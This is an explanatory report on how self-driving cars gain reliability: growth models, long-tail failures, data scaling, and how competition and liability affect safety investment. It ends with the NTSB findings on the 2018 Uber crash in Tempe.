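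One of the simplest models is named after James Duane, an engineer at General Electric who described it in the 1960s after studying machinery. He found that the failure rate fell roughly as a power of the total time on test. For a car, with T as the total miles driven, the model is:

F(T) = k × T^(−α)

The constant k sets the starting level, and α measures how quickly engineers turn failures into improvements. T has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/α) for F to fall tenfold.

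| α | Growth in total miles for one nine | Growth in total miles for three nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,150 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 19,000 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 1,000 times |

With an α of 0.5, a car's failure rate falls with the square root of the miles it has been tested. A car that fails every 1,000 miles after a million miles of testing would fail every 10,000 miles after 100 million, and every 100,000 miles after 10 billion. Reaching one failure in a million miles would take a trillion miles of testing, about a third of what all Americans drive in a year. Going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles would cut the failure rate by only 23%. If Tesla's progress followed this curve, more driving of the same kind would not get it from supervised to unsupervised driving.

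These figures look far worse than Karpathy's, but they measure miles rather than work. Waymo took until November 2017 to drive its first 4 million miles, with employees behind the wheel. Its fleet now drives about that far in a week, and passengers pay for many of the miles. If a company's total mileage grew tenfold every year, an α of 0.5 would give it a nine every two years, which is within the range Karpathy remembers at Tesla. A company can therefore add nines at a steady rate even if each one takes far more miles than the last, as long as its fleet can keep growing fast enough. A company that has already driven 10 billion miles can't keep up that growth for much longer.

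The program in Butler and Finelli's experiment, described earlier, shows the same difference between repairs and testing. Each added nine took roughly the same number of repairs, about 1.6. But the number of test runs needed to find the next fault rose roughly tenfold with each nine, because a program that fails a tenth as often takes ten times as long to fail again. That program was small, and programmers could remove its separate faults one at a time. A neural network may not improve as regularly.

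### Why the last failures are the hardest

The usual explanation for slow progress is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. Arnoud gave several examples from Waymo's cars. A reflection in the side of a bus looked like a second car on camera. A figure lying in the back of a pickup truck looked like a pedestrian, and braking hard for it at 35 miles an hour could have caused a rear-end crash. The rear window of the car in front reflected an overhead motorway sign, which seemed to be standing on the road.

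Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who criticised staged releases, argues that fixing such surprises one by one may achieve very little if most of them are of types that nobody has met before. For example, two hypothetical cars might each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car has ten types of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles, while the second has 10,000 types, each occurring once in 10 billion miles.

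Now suppose that engineers drive each car 100 million miles and permanently fix every type of surprise they encounter. They will almost certainly encounter all ten of the first car's types, and its expected rate of surprises will fall by more than 99.99%. They will fix about 100 of the second car's types, but its expected rate will fall by only 1%. After 10 billion miles, the second car's rate would still be 37% of the original.

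Real cars probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that situations ten times as rare are about three times as numerous. Each tenfold increase in driving then lets the developer find and fix the next-rarest group, and the failure rate falls by a factor of about three. The developer needs to drive 100 times as far for each additional nine of reliability, as in the Duane model with an α of 0.5. If the rarer situations were no more numerous than the more common ones, ten times as far would be enough. If they were ten times as numerous, testing and repairing would hardly help. Nobody has published a count of driving situations that would show which assumption is closest to the truth.

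This calculation assumes that each repair fixes one type of situation and creates no new faults. Retraining can cause regressions, so the second assumption is too optimistic. The first may be too pessimistic, since a good repair can cover situations that nobody has seen. Arnoud told an MIT student that Waymo wanted its software to learn general principles of safe driving and was not trying to build a library of events, because software that handled five known situations perfectly could still fail on the sixth. The rival estimates depend mainly on how many situations a typical repair covers. If that number stays large as failures become rarer, each additional nine may take about the same amount of work.

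### Where the work goes

Developers have to find rare situations before they can deal with them. By late 2017 Waymo had driven in 20 cities and built a 90-acre mock town on a former air force base in California to stage situations its cars had rarely encountered. In one test, people dropped boxes in front of the car while another vehicle left it no room to swerve.

People then have to label the recordings, marking which shapes are pedestrians and which are traffic cones, so that the networks can learn from them. Arnoud said that a robust system often needed millions of labelled examples, although software already produced many of the labels and people corrected its mistakes. Some newer models need less labelling. A network that predicts how road users will move can learn from recordings of what they did next, without anyone marking the right answer.

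Simulation lets a developer test many variations of situations its cars have already encountered. In 2017 Waymo ran 25,000 virtual cars day and night, and they covered 2.5 billion simulated miles, about 600 times the distance its real cars had ever driven. Engineers could replay a real encounter with the other car going faster, or with a pedestrian added. But these variations don't sample the situations the developer has yet to discover, so the simulated miles cannot simply be added to T in the Duane formula.

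Regression testing takes more work as reliability improves. A developer that keeps every difficult case it has found has to run all of them on each release and investigate each failure. This work depends on the total number of cases, not the number found recently, so it tends to grow even if each new case takes the same effort to fix.

Redundancy can add a nine with less work. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million times, so adding one sensor gains three nines. If 1% of each sensor's misses come from something that blinds both, such as dense fog, they both miss about one obstacle in 91,000, and the gain is two nines. Arnoud listed complementary sensors among Waymo's main defences against errors such as reflections. Kelly similarly argues that a company can't reach the next nine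 by doing more of what it already does, and has to reorganise the work or invent something. If he is right, reliability would improve in uneven steps rather than smoothly.

Remote staff can also reduce the failures that passengers notice without improving the software. Karpathy told Patel that "in some sense, we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, though he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Remote advice to a stationary car reduces the number of stranded cars but does little to lower the crash rate. It also makes the cost of reliability easier to see, since a fleet that needs help a tenth as often needs far fewer staff to provide it.

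### What disengagement reports can show

The longest public record of progress is California's disengagement reports, which count how often test cars stopped driving themselves. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* cites an analysis of three years of road tests by Banerjee and co-authors. Disengagements per mile fell as the companies' total mileage grew, which a growth model would predict, but the companies were still short of their targets after millions of miles.

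Zhao and colleagues fitted several growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and tested how well each predicted later disengagements. They improved the forecasts by recalibrating them, which means using the errors in a model's past predictions to correct its later ones. The need for this correction is a reason to distrust any single growth curve, especially one extended over several nines of reliability.

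*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) studied the reports for December 2017 to November 2019 from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, the four companies out of 34 that had tested the most. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) defends this use of the data and argues that the rate of disengagements can represent the reliability of the car's AI. The reports give the exact date of each event and each car's monthly mileage, which is more than most companies publish about failures.

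Zhao and colleagues disagree, arguing that the rate also depends on the safety driver. The car initiates some disengagements when it detects a problem, but the driver initiates others, and may step in needlessly or fail to step in when it matters. Suppose a car's dangerous errors fall from 100 to 50 per million miles, and its drivers, who now have less to do, catch 60% of them instead of 90%. Recorded disengagements fall from 90 to 30, so the software seems to have improved threefold when its error rate has only halved. The number of errors that nobody catches has doubled, from 10 to 20.

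The trend in a company's disengagement rate can also mislead if the company moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a city centre. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the reports' information about each event is too basic to identify the cause. It puts the best rate of 2019 at 76 disengagements per million miles, or one every 13,000 miles, and calls the trend promising. But it considers such testing unlikely to produce enough evidence for a claim about reliability in all environments.

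The reports also don't record how many engineers worked on the software or what they did. They contain miles and events, so even a perfect record of disengagements would show how reliability grew with miles driven, but not how much work each added nine took.

### Does more training data buy more nines?

Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure how driving software improves as developers give it more data and computing power. They use two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the software processes a recording of a drive, and researchers compare its plan with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, which is closer to real driving, the software controls a simulated car, so a small error can put the car in a position where the software makes a larger one.

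Waymo's researchers ran the largest of these studies. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Their error fell as a power of the computing used in training, C, plus a constant:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

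The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows, while L∞ remains. In the closed-loop test, the models drove in 30-second simulated scenarios. A model failed a scenario if it collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell in a similar way as computing grew.

Under a pure power law, as in the Duane model, each nine would require the same multiple of everything the developer had already used. Each nine would therefore cost much more than the last, unless computing became cheaper at the same pace. The constant is a bigger obstacle. If a model fails 200 scenarios and the constant accounts for 100 of them, unlimited computing would only halve the failures, a gain of less than a third of a nine. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constant reflects the limits of their study, including the size of the dataset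 and the simplified scene descriptions they gave the models. They also caution that their computing budgets spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude, too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

The other studies all find that more data helps, but they differ on how much. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and measured, among other things, the average distance between failures in a simulator. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes their gains as roughly log-linear in both kinds of test, meaning each doubling of the data raised the score by about the same amount. Adding a nine of reliability, however, means making failures ten times rarer. If the distance between failures grew by one mile with every doubling, going from one mile to ten would take nine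 doublings, and going from ten to 100 would take another 90.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng et al., 2024) used about 30,000 hours of driving and found a power law in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones. Baniodeh and colleagues cite the study as finding a power law in both kinds of test, a more favourable result than the study's own summary reports. Without this distinction, a developer could take steady progress on recordings as a sign of steady progress on the road.

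The content of the data seems to matter as well as the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Zheng and colleagues got more from adding rare scenarios than from adding scenarios at random. Ordinary driving provides few of these rare scenarios. In the NVIDIA dataset, the car was keeping to its lane 92% of the time, and only 5% of the driving was on snow or ice. A mileage target such as Musk's is therefore a poor guide to progress by itself. The software may learn less from a billion miles of motorway commuting than from a much smaller collection of difficult encounters, although someone has to find those encounters first.

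None of these experiments measured crashes on real roads or came close to human reliability. They covered levels of reliability at which failures are still common enough to count in a simulator, but the developers' main problem is with rarer failures.

### Could general-purpose models make later nines cheaper?

Large models trained on text and images already recognise many objects and situations. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested that self-driving had taken so long largely because its developers had to build basic perception and common sense from scratch. A current model would have some idea what to do if someone waved it down the road, even without training for that case. Patel was arguing that AI would spread through other industries faster than it had through driving, but by the same reasoning, car makers may now be able to handle the long tail with less work.

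NVIDIA offers car makers a family of open driving models called Alpamayo. It says developers can build on them "instead of rebuilding frontier capability from scratch" and overcome the shortage of data on rare situations. Musk replied in January 2026 that NVIDIA would find it "easy to get to 99%" but very hard to handle the rare situations beyond that, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia's Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*. NVIDIA and Tesla both have a commercial interest in how hard that last step is, because NVIDIA wants to sell its technology to car makers and Tesla's investors value the lead they think its data gives it.

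Karpathy, who had left Tesla three years before the interview, only partly accepted Patel's argument. He agreed that the new models generalise better, but he did not know how much of this developers were getting without extra work, and he did not think anyone was getting "magical generalization completely out of the box". He said the models were still "pretty fallible", with many gaps to fill. He also thought it might be harder in some ways to build a system for one task than to get the same ability from a model trained on everything, which supports Patel's argument.

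Better generalisation could greatly reduce the driving needed to find and repair dangerous surprises. The second invented car had 10,000 types of surprise, and 100 million miles of driving and repairs removed only 1% of the danger. Suppose a general-purpose model treats those types as 100 families, so that repairing one member of a family repairs them all. The engineers would then meet each family about once, on average, in the same 100 million miles, and would remove about 63% of the danger. After a billion miles, about 0.005% of the danger would remain.

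Nobody has shown that general-purpose models reduce the work of fixing the failures that matter most. A model that understands a waving pedestrian in most cases may still misread one in 10,000, and a developer would need a great deal of driving to find out. The model also has to run quickly on a computer in the car, which limits its size. A saving is more plausible for the early gains in reliability, because a company can now start with a model that already recognises cyclists and roadworks. More companies should therefore be able to produce an impressive demonstration, but each would still have most of the rare situations left to handle.

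## Why might competition favour features over reliability?

If general-purpose models help more companies build a convincing demonstration, those companies will compete for the same riders, car buyers and investors. Competition usually improves the qualities that buyers can judge for themselves. Buyers find it very hard to judge how rarely a company's cars crash, so a developer may gain more by adding a feature than by making its cars safer.

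### What buyers and investors can see

Suppose a customer rides 1,000 miles a year in one company's robotaxis. If the cars have one injury crash per million miles, the customer has about a 0.1% chance of being in one that year. If the cars are ten times as dangerous, the chance is only 1%. Very few customers could tell from experience which kind of car they had been using, but they would notice at once if the company began serving the airport.

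Published statistics could help customers and investors judge safety, but these come late and cover few companies. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a "natural pause" after a launch, before the fleet has driven far enough for anyone to measure its safety. They work for Waymo, the only company that publishes enough data for such a measurement, so customers and investors can't compare its crash rate with a rival's. Even the developer may not know for months that a new release is worse than the last.

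Buyers of driver assistance may be paying for convenience rather than safety. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that partial automation is a "convenience feature" and that the documented safety gains come from other equipment in the car. If he is right, car makers selling these systems compete mainly on how much of the driving the systems seem to take over.

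Competition should reward a developer for fixing common failures, such as a robotaxi stopping in the middle of a junction, because riders notice them and the company has to pay someone to deal with them. The reward shrinks as the remaining failures become rarer, although these may be the failures that kill people.

Expanding early may also bring lasting advantages. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that the first company to market can acquire scarce data and skilled staff before its rivals, and can make it hard for customers to leave. But later entrants can learn from the leader's research and wait for regulators to settle the rules, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Robotaxi customers can also switch companies by opening a different app. The argument that competition harms safety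 is much weaker if being first is worth little.

The incentive to invest in reliability also depends on who a crash may harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for a stranger's safety. A robotaxi crash can also hurt rival companies if the public stops trusting driverless cars. The developer that prevents the crash pays for all the reliability work but receives only part of the benefit.

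### Two developers and one quarter

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have enough engineers this quarter either to launch in a new city or to do reliability work on their existing service. A developer that expands alone gains $30 million in future profit, while its rival loses $30 million as customers and investors leave. If both expand, each gains $10 million.

A developer that expands also runs a 10% risk of a serious crash that reliability work would have prevented. The crash would cost that developer $200 million in compensation, suspended service and lost business, which at a 10% risk is an average of $20 million. It would also cost the other developer $150 million through lost public trust, or $15 million on average. The table shows the average results in millions of dollars.

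| | B does reliability work | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A does reliability work | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −45, B: +10 |
| A expands | A: +10, B: −45 | A: −25, B: −25 |

A does better by expanding, whatever B does. If B does reliability work, A gains $10 million instead of nothing, and if B expands, A loses $25 million instead of $45 million. B faces the same choice, so both expand and each loses $25 million, when each would have broken even if both had done reliability work. The table also leaves out harm to everyone else. If each crash causes another $150 million of harm to people who receive no compensation, the two expansions together cost those people $30 million on average.

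A higher cost for the developer that causes the crash can reverse the result.

| What a crash costs the developer that causes it | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Less than $300 million | Both expand |
| $300 million to $400 million | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| More than $400 million | Both do reliability work |

If the law made developers pay for the uncompensated $150 million, a crash would cost them $350 million. A would then do reliability work only if it thought B was more than 50% likely to do the same. If the crash also cost the developer another $60 million in business by damaging its reputation, both would do reliability work whatever they expected of each other.

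But managers respond to the risk they perceive. If they put the chance of a crash at 5% when it is really 10%, the two thresholds double to $600 million and $800 million. An overconfident developer may expand even when the law makes it pay the full cost of a crash.

The result also depends on the value of being first. Suppose customers were slow to switch, so that expanding alone gained only $15 million and staying behind lost only $5 million. Both developers would then do reliability work without any change in the law.

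### Races with more than two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to develop very powerful AI. The paper notes that the model can also apply to other technologies where the first to succeed gains a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing. If e is 0, they don't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

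Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, the lower safety increases the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ / (e × n)

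If the result is above one, the teams take every precaution. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

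Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up. The danger can also increase when every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leader then takes risks if a rival is close behind, though it takes full precautions if its lead is large enough.

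Self-driving companies resemble these teams in that they have a limited number of engineers and can watch one another launch in new cities and raise money. But the model has a single winner, whereas several robotaxi companies can operate at once, and a company that comes second in one city can still be first in another. Askell and colleagues use the term "perpetual race" for a contest with no finish line, and they think companies in one would still hurry if the gaps between them were small.

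The model also treats safety purely as a handicap, but some reliability work helps a robotaxi company compete, because it has to make its software fairly reliable before it can remove the driver. And only the winner's precautions matter in the model, whereas a real company in third place can still kill someone. The percentages in the table therefore don't apply to robotaxis. The model still suggests that a developer with a close rival has more reason to skimp on safety than one with a long lead.

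### Why doesn't every industry cut corners?

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't abandon safety to do so. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. These companies still compete, but none can profitably let safety fall below a tolerable level.

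The history of aviation is broadly consistent with this. The United States began removing most controls on airline fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules, and flying continued to get safer as competition increased. But Boeing developed the 737 Max under pressure to match a new Airbus model, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. These cases can't isolate the effect of competition, because technology and regulation were also changing. Car recalls are even harder to interpret, since a manufacturer that searches more thoroughly for defects may recall more cars.

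Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make rivals more likely to cooperate on safety. In terms of the two-developer example, A is more likely to do reliability work if:

- it trusts B to do the same;
- both gain more when both do it;
- it loses less if B expands anyway;
- it gains less by expanding alone;
- both lose more when both expand.

The developers can't easily trust each other, because B can see that A has opened a city but not whether A did the reliability work first. They also can't simply agree to stay out of new cities, because that could break the laws against collusion. But they face the same choice every quarter. If A would respond to B's expansion by expanding in every later quarter, B gains $10 million now and loses $25 million in each quarter that follows. B would then do better to continue with reliability work unless it cares very little about the future,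 as a company about to run out of money might.

An industry can also regulate itself. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. A similar body for self-driving companies would probably also need a government regulator to monitor it and impose penalties.

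### Does liability make cars safer?

The payoff example suggests that higher liability encourages reliability work, but both developers in it already have a service to protect. A company still developing its first car might respond to higher liability by giving up. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, studied this choice with a model based on the American car market. In the model, one company decides how much to invest in an automated car's safety, when to launch it and what to charge. The law makes the company pay a fixed share of crash damage.

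If the company must pay a larger share of the damage, its cars are safer in the long run, but they launch later and sell less, so it has less reason to invest early on. For the first eight years, the car is safest if the company pays none of the damage. The strictest rule under which the company still develops the car takes 20 years to produce the safest car. If the share is above 29%, the company never develops the car. This threshold is weak evidence about the real industry because Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of safety investment so that some threshold would exist.

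A negligence rule works better in their model. The company pays only if its car falls below a set safety standard. This rule encourages early investment without reducing safety later. Requiring the car to meet a minimum standard before launch has a similar effect. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, also concludes that several familiar negligence rules can work for automated vehicles. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) would instead use liability mainly to compensate victims and rely on safety regulation to make companies invest enough.

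In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, a company invests in safety even when it has no liability, because customers who bear the cost of crashes will pay more for a safer car. This supports the view that markets can reward safety, but the model's customers respond to the car's actual crash rate, which real customers seldom know. The model also has only one company, so it can't show what happens when a rival launches first. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) has the same limitation. It models a single manufacturer, and product liability makes it riskier for that manufacturer to design an aggressive car.

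Evidence on how liability affects real companies is mixed. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to improve safety, and as many said it had stopped them from introducing new products. Ben-Shahar (2005) argues that liability also weakens a manufacturer's incentive to find out how risky its existing products are. This would be a serious drawback for self-driving cars, because developers have to discover rare faults before they can fix them.

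### The cost of waiting

Delaying a launch to do more reliability work can also lead to more deaths if the car is already safer than the human drivers it would replace. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND study of test mileage, and David Groves examined this risk, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
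|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years from launch until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, uses 500 possible futures to compare launching cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. According to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, launching early also saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions". RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of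 Nuro, a self-driving company, and says this did not influence the work.

These totals depend on the researchers' assumptions about the future. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that users enter how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve, because the model doesn't predict either. They expect early deployment to speed up improvement because the software learns from driving more miles, but this is an input to the model, so the model cannot confirm it.

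A simpler calculation, with constant traffic and steady adoption, gives almost the same ratio between the two totals, so it can be used to test which assumptions matter. If early deployment does nothing to speed up improvement, and the early cars don't become 90% safer until 2040, the number of lives saved by the early launch falls by only about 2%. Most of the early launch's advantage comes from giving people an extra 20 years to switch to automated cars.

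Whether the cars keep improving at all matters much more. If the early cars remained only 10% safer than human drivers, they would save fewer than a quarter as many lives as the late ones. They would have to be about 45% safer throughout the period to save as many. The RAND scenarios assume that developers would keep making their cars safer, but under competition, developers allowed to launch at 10% might put their engineers to work on new cities instead.

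Regulators would also struggle to enforce a threshold of 10%, because it would take about 51 billion miles to show that a car's death rate was 10% below the human rate (by the third formula in the section on test mileage). A developer might believe its car was slightly safer than human drivers when it was more dangerous.

The public might not accept an early launch. According to Dawid and Muehlheusser, Dieter Zetsche, then head of the car maker Daimler, said people would not tolerate automated cars even if they caused only a tenth as many deaths as conventional ones. Groves warned in 2017 that deaths the public was unprepared for could put the technology "on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between the two extremes.

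The simpler calculation can include such a backlash. Suppose a crash in 2025 stops the early launch until 2045, when the cars return 90% safer than human drivers and people adopt them as quickly as in the late scenario. They would save about 400,000 lives by 2070, fewer than if developers had waited until 2040. But if the late launch carried no such risk, the early launch would still save more lives on average unless the chance of this backlash was above roughly 75%. Serious crashes have so far stopped only individual companies' programmes, so a 20-year halt across the whole industry seems much less likely than that.

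Some of the safety benefit of robotaxis might be available without automation. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out that the average vehicle in the United States is more than twelve years old, and that switching trips to newer conventional cars could make travel much safer. A robotaxi that replaces an old car may save a life because of its airbags or brakes, in which case a new car with a human driver might have done the same.

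Airbags are also a precedent for launching a safety technology before it is perfect. According to figures cited by Scanlon and colleagues, airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009 and saved an estimated 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Engineers corrected some of the early dangers once airbags were in use. But an airbag mainly endangers people inside the car, whereas a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier considers a comparison less favourable to an early launch, the trial of a new cancer drug. People die of cancer during the trial, but few would accept that as a reason to skip it. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

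RAND's figures are more useful for judging a strict national standard than a single launch. If a developer postponed service in one city for a quarter, its cars might drive five million fewer miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.055 deaths over that distance at the 2025 national rate, so even if the developer's cars caused no deaths, it would take about 18 such delays to result in one additional death. If every developer waited and people adopted the cars later as a result, the effect would be much larger. Delaying the whole early scenario by one quarter would result in roughly 9,000 additional deaths by 2070.

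## What do the Uber and Cruise investigations show about schedule pressure?

The economic models explain why a developer might expand before its cars are reliable enough, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so. Detailed investigations of two crashes provide some. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. The investigators of the Uber crash did not list schedule pressure among the causes, and Cruise did not ask its investigators to look for it.

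### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 380 feet from the nearest crossing. An Uber test car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software, was approaching at about 44 miles an hour with one operator at the wheel. The table follows the reconstruction in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

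| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary and along the next lane, alternately |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
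| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The car was about 350 feet away when its radar first detected Herzberg. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated her as stationary, or predicted that she would travel along a lane like other traffic.

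The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for another second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently before hitting Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

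Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began, and a full emergency stop from its speed at that moment takes about 68 feet. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even if the car had started to brake at once, it would still have hit her at more than 30 miles an hour. With neither restriction, the car might just have stopped in time, or would have hit her much more slowly.

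The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down greatly. Uber had therefore disabled a system that was probably better at this task than its own.

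### Who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes?

Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance down lasted from about six seconds before impact to about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start an emergency stop and avoid the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the reason for several contributing failures.

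Uber had good reason to expect inattentive operators. People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

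Until autumn 2017, each Uber car had a second operator in the passenger seat who logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people. A second operator might not have seen Herzberg in time, because watching for pedestrians wasn't their main job. But it seems unlikely that the operator at the wheel would have watched television throughout the trip with a colleague beside her.

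Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but none worked full-time on managing the risks of road testing. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The division applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test the operator even after the crash. There was no evidence that she was impaired, but the lapse suggests that Uber's staff did not reliably follow its written rules.

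### Was Uber in a hurry?

Uber's reason for using one operator per car is the best official evidence of a wish to go faster. The company told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. With the same number of operators, it could put up to twice as many cars on the road. But extra test miles can serve reliability work as well as a launch date, because they help engineers find rare failures. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development and testing, which suggests that it did not care only about visible progress.

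Press accounts describe more specific pressure. Within days of the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions. Staff were preparing to demonstrate the cars to the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in April, and the company hoped to win approval for a driverless service in Arizona by December. Employees later told Business Insider that engineers had restricted the car's emergency manoeuvres to give Khosrowshahi a smooth ride. The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents and that operators were not properly trained.

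Most of these allegations come from unnamed people who may have had grievances. Miller's email is better evidence because he wrote it before the fatal crash. It shows that he had told Uber's managers about poor safety practices, but not that a deadline had caused them. The story about the smooth ride is compatible with the reason Uber gave investigators for delaying the brakes, since a car that brakes for no reason is dangerous and unpleasant to ride in.

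The NTSB established that Uber removed several safeguards and put nothing adequate in their place, but none of its 19 findings mentions a deadline or a competitor. The claim that Uber did this to meet a deadline is an inference. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, gave a simpler explanation in a separate statement, arguing that the company had become complacent because its tests seemed to be going well.

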